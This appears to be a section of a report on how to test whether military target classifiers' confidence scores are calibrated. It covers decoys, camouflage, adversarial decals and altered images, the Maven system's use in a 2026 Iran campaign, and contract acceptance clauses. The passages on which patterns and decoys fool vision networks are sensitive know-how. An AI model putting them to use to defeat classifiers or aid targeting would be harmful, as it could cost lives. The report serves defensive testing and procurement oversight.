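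## Tests with decoys, camouflage and manipulated images

Nobody had disguised the vehicles in the radar benchmarks to fool a classifier. In a war, a classifier that searches for missile launchers will also process images of civilian trucks that resemble them, wooden or inflatable dummies, and real launchers under nets. An enemy who breaks into the data link might also alter the images. In any of these situations, a network can give a wrong label with a confidence score close to 1.

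### Why scores can rise far from the training data

Softmax is part of the reason a classifier can give a strange object a high confidence score. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that softmax only compares the known classes with one another. The score can be high because, in common networks, a strange object can produce a much higher raw value for one class than for the others, rather than the similar values one might expect.

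Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying an image's pixel values by a large enough factor can push the top score arbitrarily close to 1. The proof applies to networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw value is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. As the factor increases, the image eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the differences between the raw values grow linearly with the factor. Softmax depends only on those differences, so the top score approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical weights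 in a region.

Here is an invented example with the constants set to zero:

| Pixel values multiplied by | Tank | Launcher | Truck | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 0.9997 |

The object looks no more like a tank in the last row than in the first. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because with a temperature of 2 the score still reaches 0.98, at a factor of 20 instead of 10.

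The theorem assumes that inputs have no upper limit, but the pixel values of a stored photograph do. Hein and colleagues therefore brightened images of random noise until each network was 99.9 percent confident, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. On all four networks, at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images still received confidence above 95 percent. Radar echoes vary in strength far more than photographs vary in brightness, so a tester should check how the software responds to an echo stronger than any in the training data.

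Developers can prevent the extreme case. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that scores for the original classes then can't become arbitrarily high far from the training data. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low scores on noise. The table shows the average top score of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with and without this extra training:

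| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained for low scores on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was right 91.1 percent of the time, and its scores were only about 4 points too high on average. In the other three rows, every label it gives is wrong because the correct class isn't on its list. Its ECE on house numbers is therefore its average score, 0.80.

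The extra training removed the classifier's confidence on noise but did not change its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are the most similar to the training images. The CIFAR-100 result is a problem for a military buyer, who has more reason to worry about a truck that resembles a launcher than about noise.

### Unfamiliar vehicles that resemble known ones

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of resemblance with photographs of aircraft. They trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others. The software accepted an aircraft as one of the known variants if its score passed a cutoff. It accepted 86.9 percent of the unknown aircraft that scored at least 0.9, even though the cutoff was strict enough to reject 47.5 percent of the aircraft from known variants.

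With the newer network, the software correctly labelled and accepted 49.5 percent of the known aircraft, up from 10.1 percent with the older one. But it also accepted more of the high-scoring unknown aircraft, up from 48.4 percent. A vendor's report of improved accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classifier handles unfamiliar vehicles better. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such overconfidence to overlap between known and unknown classes in a network's internal representation of the images.

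These percentages leave out the unknown aircraft that scored below 0.9. For a similar test on birds, Chen and colleagues give enough figures to work out how common high scores were. The software accepted 16.3 percent of all unknown birds and 44.2 percent of those that scored at least 0.9. The cutoff for acceptance must have been above 0.9, because otherwise the software would have accepted all of the second group. So every accepted bird scored at least 0.9, and birds with such scores made up about 37 percent (0.163/0.442) of the unknown birds.

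Chen and colleagues propose checking whether an image lies close to the training images of the predicted class and whether it fits the known data as a whole. These checks cut the acceptance of high-scoring unknown aircraft to 7.1 percent, but the software then rejected 69.8 percent of known aircraft. That loss might be acceptable in a weapon, but it would make a surveillance system of little use.

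The most relevant radar experiment is in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025). Ebersole and Zelnio work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. "Confusers" are non-target vehicles that a classifier should reject. The researchers combined the SAMPLE and MSTAR radar images and chose ten classes as targets. They trained networks to reject three other classes, and kept the remaining classes out of training to test the networks on unfamiliar vehicles.

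To decide whether to reject a vehicle, they didn't use the confidence score. They used the overall size of the 128 numbers that enter the network's last layer, having trained the networks to make it large for targets and small for confusers. They then averaged 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, a method called ensembling. In the table, separation (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen target has a larger value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar vehicle, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

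| Measured images in training | Networks | Separation | Accuracy on targets | Accuracy including confusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 0 | 25 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 250 | 25 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |

The ensemble was better than a single network in every column when 250 measured images were added to the synthetic ones, but worse in every column with synthetic images alone, so a vendor can't substitute an ensemble for measured data. Even the best ensemble in the table fell from 92 to 74 percent accuracy when the test included confusers, because it mislabelled many of them, mostly as two of the ten targets.

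Flynn and colleagues also tried a small extra network that learns to combine the 25 outputs, which raised the last figure to 76.3 percent. They call this "Weighted Model Calibration". Despite the name, a vendor who cited these results would still need to show that the scores of the accepted vehicles are calibrated.

### Printed patterns and disguises

An enemy can also change how a real vehicle looks. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested printed decals meant to stop networks from recognizing a vehicle seen from above. In simulation, one decal had a success rate of 12.1 percent. The researchers detected no effect when they photographed printed decals, but their upper bound on the success rate was 13.3 percent, so the simulated figure could still be right. Twenty-one independent trials without a success would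 give the same bound.

They also compared each decal with another object of the same size. Most of the raw effect on object detectors came from having anything on the roof, and no detector did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the decal than with the comparison object. A tester who omits that comparison could mistake the effect of ordinary clutter for the effect of an attack. Shrestha and colleagues review earlier physical tests, which had conflicting results. One study found a large gap between digital and physical results, while another reported that its patches worked on real cars viewed from overhead.

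*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines cameras that protect a port from explosive drone boats. Patterns digitally added to the hull hid the boat from the camera software in up to 29 percent of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. If radar tracks a boat that the camera software hasn't detected, the mismatch can trigger an alarm, but a hostile boat mislabelled as a "fishing vessel" doesn't trigger that alarm.

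Reifschneider therefore considers a physical disguise the greater threat, and notes that Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on shipping. The paper assumes that such a disguise leads the classifier to label the boat harmless, and tests whether other checks could still catch it. One check compares the label with how quickly the boat is closing on the port. It flagged 94 to 95 percent of simulated recreational boats that made a direct run at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, whereas a check on speed alone flagged 12 percent. Together, the two checks gave false alarms on 4.9 percent of harmless traffic and on 12.3 percent of recreational boats. The tests used recorded transponder tracks instead of radar, so real performance may differ.

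The hostile boats were a rare target in this research too, with 261 images among more than 25,000.

### Decoys in recent wars

There is good evidence that decoys have fooled people. In 2022, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. The copies could be indistinguishable from real launchers through Russian drone cameras. A senior Ukrainian official said that they drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The official was anonymous and had an interest in the story being believed, but the Post reviewed photographs of the replicas, and a US diplomat said that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

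The evidence about automated recognition is thinner. Russia covered parked bombers with car tires, and The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed the purpose. The Defense Post quotes Moore as saying that many computer vision models will struggle to recognize a plane with tires on its wings. This is an informed judgment from someone with no commercial interest in decoys, but it isn't a test result. It also concerns aircraft that a model fails to detect, which receive no confidence score.

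Other reports describe what armies buy or intend. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, an article in the German newspaper taz, cites trade data suggesting that Russia has imported inflatable aircraft, tanks and launchers worth about 110 million euros, mostly from China. The article says the decoys imitate heat and radio emissions and can deceive radar, but it doesn't describe a trial. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) that Russian forces have set up false positions with mannequins, hoping to distract drones that use machine vision.

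Sellers of decoys have the strongest reason to exaggerate, but Édouard Maurin, who founded a company that develops them, is unusually frank. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he describes a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker, but calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". A buyer could reasonably expect other manufacturers to be as clear about which effects they have observed.

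Decoys and camouflage can also work together. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes conspicuous dummy weapons placed near well-hidden real ones. Suppose an area has ten dummies in the open and ten real launchers under nets. If a detector labels all ten dummies but only two of the real ones as launchers, each with 0.95 confidence, then 2 of its 12 labels (17 percent) are right. Hiding the launchers makes the score less reliable because it reduces the number of correct labels but not the number of wrong ones.

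### Altered images

Researchers have known for years that small changes to an image's pixels can change a network's label. Hein and colleagues also recorded confidence scores, which averaged between 0.999 and 1.000 on images altered to mislead their ordinary networks.

The CIFAR-10 network gave genuine test images an average score of 0.949, lower than its average for the altered images. In a randomly chosen pair of one genuine and one altered image, the genuine one would have scored higher only about 3 percent of the time. Raising the engagement threshold would therefore have removed genuine images first. Training the network to give noise low scores reduced its average on altered images to 0.633, but the same training reduced the CIFAR-100 network's average only to 0.863.

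Digital manipulation is close to a worst case because someone must change the image after the sensor has recorded it. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize that printed patterns must still work despite the effects of ink, lighting, distance and the camera. Reifschneider compared attackers who had access to the network itself, a related network or only an unrelated one, and found that the hull patterns hid boats less often as that access decreased.

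### Why calibration on ordinary data gives no guarantee

An enemy can choose which objects to put in front of the sensor based on what fools the classifier. Snow and fog can also upset calibration, but they occur regardless of the classifier's weaknesses.

Maurin describes cheap unarmed drones that Russia sends alongside armed ones, with a lens-shaped reflector that makes the two look much alike on radar, and cites media reports that these decoys made up half of some swarms. Suppose both kinds produced identical radar images. A classifier could then do no better than score each drone by the share that are armed, so a score of 0.5 for "armed" would be calibrated on a night when half are. If Russia sent four decoys for every armed drone the next night, the right score would be 0.2. Because the images would be the same, no network could detect the change from them, and no recalibration could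 suit both nights.

Knowing the mix wouldn't be enough either, because the enemy can also change the decoys. Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires* points out that if developers added pictures of tire-covered bombers to the training data, Russia could cover the bombers with something else. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation, describes a decoy drone with a live camera that shows Russia where Ukraine's air defenses are. The camera could also give Russia feedback on which decoys draw fire.

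A vendor has no fixed population on which to calibrate the scores. A test set that includes decoys reflects only past choices. It is still useful, because armies reuse equipment and a network can learn to recognize a decoy it has seen before, but good calibration on it doesn't carry over to the next design.

Testers can still promise some things, because enemies have limited money and some things are hard to fake. In Reifschneider's study, a boat that starts 6 nautical miles away and stays below the closing-rate limit needs about 31 minutes to arrive. That holds however many boats the enemy sends and whatever they look like, so it doesn't depend on the population of boats. But a boat that turns toward the port late can leave the defenders about a minute between the alarm and its arrival.

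### What a tester can report

A tester can put decoys in front of the sensor and count how many would get through:

Decoy pass rate at t = decoys labelled as targets with a score of at least t / all decoys presented

Here t is the engagement threshold. Chen and colleagues use a related measure that divides by only the unknown objects that scored at least t. If t is 0.9, 10 of 200 decoys score above it, and the software accepts 8 of those 10, their measure is 80 percent and the pass rate is 4 percent. The pass rate is how often a decoy works, whereas their measure is how often a second check fails to catch a high-scoring mistake.

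The tester should report each type of decoy separately. Suppose the tester tries 20 decoys of each of three types, and 0, 1 and 14 pass. The average pass rate is 25 percent, but an enemy who learns the results will build only the third type, which passes 70 percent of the time. Small samples also make the rate for each type uncertain. If 3 of 30 decoys of one type pass, the true rate for that type could be as high as 24 percent at the 95 percent statistical confidence level.

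A pass rate means little without the share of real targets that pass at the same threshold, because a classifier that never gives a high score will reject every decoy. With both figures, a commander can supply a guess about the enemy:

Share of passed objects that are real = h / (h + r × d)

where h is the pass rate for real targets, d is the pass rate for decoys, and r is the number of decoys per real target. This leaves out other kinds of mistake. If 80 percent of real launchers pass, the results are:

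| Decoys per real launcher | Share real if 10% of decoys pass | Share real if 1% of decoys pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% |
| 5 | 62% | 94% |
| 10 | 44% | 89% |

The table keeps what the tester measured apart from what nobody can measure in advance, which is how many decoys the enemy will use.

Testers need to measure the pass rate of civilian look-alikes separately from that of decoys. A missile fired at a wooden launcher is wasted, but one fired at a civilian truck may kill the driver, so the 99-to-1 weighting of errors applies to the truck. If there is one such truck for every launcher and 80 percent of launchers pass, then at most 0.8 percent of the trucks can pass for launchers to make up 99 percent of the passed objects. To show this at the 95 percent confidence level, a tester would need about 370 independent trucks, none of which pass, though trucks are much easier to obtain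 than launchers.

The report should also state what the people who built the decoys knew about the classifier and how many attempts they had. A 2 percent pass rate for decoys from a team that never saw the classifier may be less reassuring than a 5 percent pass rate for decoys from a team that could try each one on it first.

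## What is known from classifiers in military use

Armed forces have used target classifiers in several wars, but they publish very little about the classifiers' confidence scores. The best-known exception came in December 2021, when Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that did badly in a test.

### The Air Force test

Defense One covered the remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program worked well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" when it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

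The program's confidence worried Simpson most. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Simpson said, and called the program "confidently wrong". Simpson blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

Simpson's remark about confidence is ambiguous. If the average score was 0.90, it was 65 percentage points too high, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.65. But Simpson may have meant that the program was confident about 90 percent of its labels. If "confident" meant any score above 0.5, the average score could have been as low as about 0.45, which is 20 points too high. The article's headline fits the first reading better, because it presents 90 percent as the program's own estimate of its success rate.

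Neither Simpson nor the Air Force seems to have published the number of detections, the distribution of scores or the scores on the original sensor. Even four independent detections, each scored 0.90, would be strong evidence that the program was overconfident if only one was right, because a calibrated classifier would do that badly in only about one test in 270. The size of the error is much harder to estimate without the sample size. With one right out of four, the true share correct could be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent at the 95 percent statistical confidence level. With 25 right out of 100, the range would be 17 to 35 percent. Detections of several missiles in one image would also provide less information than the same number of independent detections.

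The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them caused the failure. Defense One describes only a change of sensor data in a test and mentions no combat or field exercise, although some later accounts say the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions".

Simpson's account is secondhand and concerns one unnamed program. It is believable mainly because laboratory experiments on dataset shift show the same pattern. It is also a counterexample to a hope raised a year earlier by Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020). That article covered a Defense Intelligence Agency experiment and described overconfidence as a trait of expert humans that machines don't necessarily share.

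### Why precision figures don't measure calibration

Precision is the share of reported detections that are real. In one set of figures from 2021, it was 44 percent for AI alone, about 85 percent for humans alone and over 95 percent for the two together. These figures are hard to trace to a published test, so they deserve little weight. Even if they are accurate, they don't show whether any confidence score was calibrated.

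Suppose a classifier reports 1,000 launchers and 440 are real. Its precision is 44 percent, whatever confidence scores it gave. It is calibrated if it gave every report a score of 0.44, but overconfident by 46 percentage points if it gave every report 0.90.

Suppose an analyst then reviews the reports and keeps all 440 real launchers and 20 of the false ones. The classifier and analyst together have a precision of 440/460, or 96 percent, but the classifier's scores haven't changed. If the screen still shows 0.90 beside each remaining report, that score will look slightly too low. A commander should want to know the combined figure because it is good evidence that the analyst can spot mistakes, but it can't support a vendor's claim about the scores.

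The same problem affects the figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI program for finding targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy falls below 30 percent. If Maven's confidence scores were calibrated in both cases, they would average about 0.60 overall and less than 0.30 in bad conditions. The article gives no average scores, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

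Livingstone also quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, who says automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This figure is closer to a probability of detection, despite its apparent similarity to the previous finding.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that an accuracy of 30 to 60 percent is not really different from indiscriminate targeting. That would be fair if commanders acted on every label. But a classifier that is right 60 percent of the time could give 200 of 1,000 detections a score of 0.99 and the other 800 a score of about 0.50, and be calibrated at both. A commander who acted only on the first group would make about two mistakes in 200. The Pentagon could answer Khlaaf's objection by publishing evidence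 that Maven's high scores are this reliable.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video with computer vision. Palantir's Maven Smart System now does much more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used it in the campaign that began on February 28, 2026. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also helped commanders identify targets, choose a unit to strike them and select the weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude, which had been part of Palantir's system since late 2024, helped list targets and rank them by strategic importance.

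A rank such as "third most important radar station" doesn't give the probability that the object is a radar station, so nobody can test its calibration in the sense used here. Maven's computer vision may well attach confidence scores to its labels, but a score may no longer be shown once other software has combined the label with data from other sources.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, but this is not a count of how many times a classifier was tested. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites usually come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Accounts of the first day also differ on how many targets the software generated. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026)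 reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Livingstone writes that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Both cite the Washington Post.

None of these accounts includes a confidence score paired with its outcome. No calibration data for Maven, or for any other targeting system in use, appears to be public. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the safety tests that AI companies run before releasing a language model don't cover military decision support.

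### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, including 123 children. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts put the death toll above 170. The mission's findings don't settle what part AI played in the strike.

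As of October 23, 2026, the Pentagon had not published the results of its own investigation, so most of what is public about the cause comes from leaks. In March, an unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since.

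According to all the leaks, US records were out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and people briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had relied on old intelligence about the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in a 2019 note that went unseen.

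Sources agree less about AI's role. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. But in October, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review who said, according to EconoTimes' summary, that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. In retired general David Petraeus's opinion, a human made the final decision.

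The March and October accounts are compatible. People may have left a wrong entry in a database, and Maven may then have recommended the site because of that entry. If so, better calibration of an image classifier would probably not have prevented the strike. A classifier could have correctly labelled the school "building, 0.99" while the database still listed it as military.

No public account mentions a confidence score for the school, so the strike is not evidence that Maven's scores are miscalibrated. The lack of such evidence doesn't support a vendor's claim that they are calibrated, either. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much, if true, describes the operators' trust and doesn't show whether the scores were calibrated.

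### What operational records can measure

Combat could in principle provide the test data that vendors lack. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, says that operators can verify a classifier's identification of an enemy vehicle "in principle at least", and retrain the model if the identification is wrong. To measure calibration this way, someone has to record the confidence score, the label, the software version and the object's true identity, and be able to match them.

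The US military has struggled to establish even whether AI was involved in a particular strike. In February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. One strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI's role for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the targeting technology. If investigators can't tell whether AI was involved in a strike, they can't match the strike's outcome to a classifier's confidence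 score.

The recorded outcome may also be wrong. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate, but Klare notes that journalists reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Anyone who used the official claim as ground truth would conclude that every target label was correct and that any score below 1 was underconfident.

Analysts may also agree with a label that is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives 100 detections a score of 0.90 and 70 are right. Analysts who can see the label and score confirm all 70, but also accept 20 of the 30 mistakes because they trust the software. The records show 90 correct labels out of 100, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. To avoid this, reviewers should work without seeing the label or the score, and preferably with images from another sensor.

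Even without ground truth, records can show how many detections scored above the engagement threshold, whether the average score has changed since last month, and how often analysts reject a label. A sudden increase in rejections is a good reason to investigate, even though it doesn't give the true error rate.

### When only some outcomes are known

Even with perfect records, the military usually learns the truth only about objects that it struck or examined closely. These objects aren't a random sample, because analysts tend to pursue detections supported by other evidence, such as a radio intercept from the same place. Those detections are more likely to be right.

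In this invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 objects "launcher" with a score of 0.90:

| Detections | Number | Real launchers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck or reviewed | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Neither | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |

The military has outcomes only for the top row. From those records, a vendor could honestly report that labels scored 0.90 are right 95 percent of the time and that the classifier is slightly underconfident, when it is overconfident by 23 percentage points. A longer campaign wouldn't correct this error if the military selected the outcomes in the same way.

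If analysts review only the detections that look doubtful, the records will instead make the classifier seem worse than it is.

The usual correction is to review a random sample of the remaining detections. Suppose testers choose 100 of the 800 at random, establish what each object was, and find that 60 are launchers. Simply adding these to the first group gives 250 right out of 300, or 83 percent, which is still too high. Each of the 100 has to stand for eight detections, because testers had a one-in-eight chance of choosing it. The general formula is

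Estimated share correct = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / πᵢ)

where N is the total number of detections, the sum covers those with a known outcome, cᵢ is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong, and πᵢ is the chance that detection i had of being checked. That chance is 1 for the first 200 and 1/8 for the others, so the estimate is

(190 × 1 + 60 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.67

Sampling only 100 makes the figure uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, but even the upper end, 74 percent, is far below 90 percent.

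The correction works only if every detection has some chance of being checked. If reviewers never examine detections deep inside enemy territory, weighting cannot reveal how accurate those labels are. Reviewers will also fail to identify some of the objects they examine, because a truck may have driven away or the only image may be too blurred. Leaving those cases out brings back the original problem, since the objects that are hardest to identify may also be the ones the classifier most often gets wrong.

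Testers can instead calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose they identify 80 of the 100 sampled objects, of which 50 are launchers, and can't identify the other 20. If none of the 20 is a launcher, an estimated 59 percent of all 1,000 detections are correct. If all 20 are launchers, the estimate is 75 percent. Both estimates are below 90 percent, so the testers can conclude that the classifier is overconfident even though they couldn't identify every object. If the range had included 90 percent, they would have needed more evidence.

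For a rare target, there may be too few detections to sample. If a classifier puts only 30 launchers above the engagement threshold in a whole campaign, reviewers should try to check all 30. Even if every label is right, they can conclude with 95 percent statistical confidence only that at least 90.5 percent of such labels are correct, assuming the detections are independent. A large war could provide more detections. The White House list for Iran includes 1,500 air defense targets, about four times the number of images per class in Lee and Kim's MSTAR test, and these were presumably separate targets rather than repeated views of one vehicle. There is no public information on how many of them a classifier found or what scores it gave them.

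## What military requirements and contracts say about calibration

Combat records rarely show whether a classifier's scores are calibrated, so a buyer's best chance to check is before accepting delivery. The vendor only has to meet the contract's acceptance criteria, the measurable conditions for delivery. US military policy includes plenty of advice for contract writers about accuracy and access to data, but the main public texts on testing set no limit on calibration error.

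### The metrics in the testing rules

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 does not mention calibration or confidence scores. It requires a program's test strategy to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and to explain how testers will derive further metrics for the mission. A program can therefore include calibration among those further metrics without a change in policy, but it is not required to.

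Precision is close to what a buyer needs, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's confidence scores are too high. To find out, testers only have to save the scores for the labels used to calculate precision and compare their average with the precision.

The manual covers classifiers trained on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI, so it would apply to a network that labels radar images but not to a language model that ranks the resulting targets.

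The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing has a longer list of classification metrics. It adds two ways of averaging precision and recall, and curves that show how false alarms increase as the classifier finds more targets. Testers can calculate all of these from counts of right and wrong labels, or from the order of the scores. The list doesn't include calibration, and none of these metrics shows whether labels with a score of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time.

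The guidebook also warns that the wrong metric can be "more harmful than using no metric at all". The warning is about how developers train and evaluate models, but it applies at least as well to contracts, because a vendor will work hardest on the metric that determines whether it gets paid.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) comes closest to asking for calibration. Its 2024 framework for testing AI models includes the question of whether a model's estimated uncertainty is "properly calibrated", but sets no measure, limit or sample size. A vendor could answer yes after measuring a low expected calibration error (ECE) on its own images. The CDAO lists its frameworks as resources for testers, so a contract would have to turn the question into a requirement.

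### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, the Pentagon released an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board can waive testing and contracting requirements that aren't set by statute. Manual 5000.101 is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but not the laws on operational testing. This makes the contract more important. Officials can drop a calibration test to save time if it appears only in a program's test strategy, but if it is also an acceptance criterion in the contract, the vendor remains bound by it until the government agrees to a change.

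The strategy also requires the military to adopt new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) within 30 days of their release, though that rule isn't aimed at radar classifiers.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, makes "assurance" one of four pillars of military AI policy and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It doesn't mention calibration. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so a badly overconfident classifier can count as reliable if no requirement covers its confidence scores.

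*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the pillars will become contract requirements. If they do, someone will have to define "reliable" numerically.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. As of early December 2026, neither text appears to be public. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the memorandum lets them classify the test methods and requires a White House review before any publication. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The first complaint is a little harsh,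 since the memorandum does say who must write the test methods.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The original policy dates to November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the 2023 version is the latest public one. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever asked for evidence of calibration.

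According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Pentagon order called for a policy that would make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A calibration result holds only for the population tested, so no vendor can honestly guarantee its scores for every lawful use. The contract can permit every lawful use but limit the calibration guarantee to the tested conditions.

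The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command may soon become a buyer too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Officials are due to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress by the end of December 2026. The milestones Vincent describes cover personnel, legislation and the choice of a commander, but not testing standards.

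### What is wrong with a one-line clause

A contract writer might require that "the system shall provide calibrated confidence, with ECE below 0.05." A vendor could deliver a dangerous classifier and still meet this requirement, which looks strict and measurable.

The most serious problem is that it pools all classes. Suppose launcher labels make up 5 percent of the detections in the test. If every one of those labels were wrong and had a score of 0.99, they would add at most 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 to the ECE. The classifier would still pass if the scores for every other label were perfectly calibrated.

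The clause also lets the vendor choose the images, the bins and the number of detections. If the test is small, a good product can fail it and a bad one can pass. The clause doesn't specify whether the test result still counts if the vendor retrains the network after delivery.

The Department of Defense guidebook advises caution about requirements that compare a system with people. It points out that "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one, and to typical or peak performance. A requirement for "confidence at least as reliable as an analyst's" would be ambiguous in the same way. Analysts' confidence also varies, so testers would first have to measure the analysts.

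### A clause that testers can check

A better clause fixes everything that the vendor could otherwise choose. This invented version covers one rare target, a missile launcher:

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Population | One launcher for every nine other vehicles, at two sites that the contractor did not use for development |
| Classes | Detections labelled "launcher"; testers report other labels separately |
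| Score band | Displayed scores of 0.90 or more |
| Conditions | The fielded sensor, at depression angles of 15 to 45 degrees, with one test in the open and another under nets |
| Measure | The share of these detections that are launchers, counting each object once per flight |
| Bound | At least 90 percent, at a statistical confidence level of 95 percent |
| Sample size | The first 61 such detections, of which at most 2 may be wrong |
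| Discrimination | The classifier must produce the 61 detections by the time testers have shown it 120 launchers, counted in the same way |
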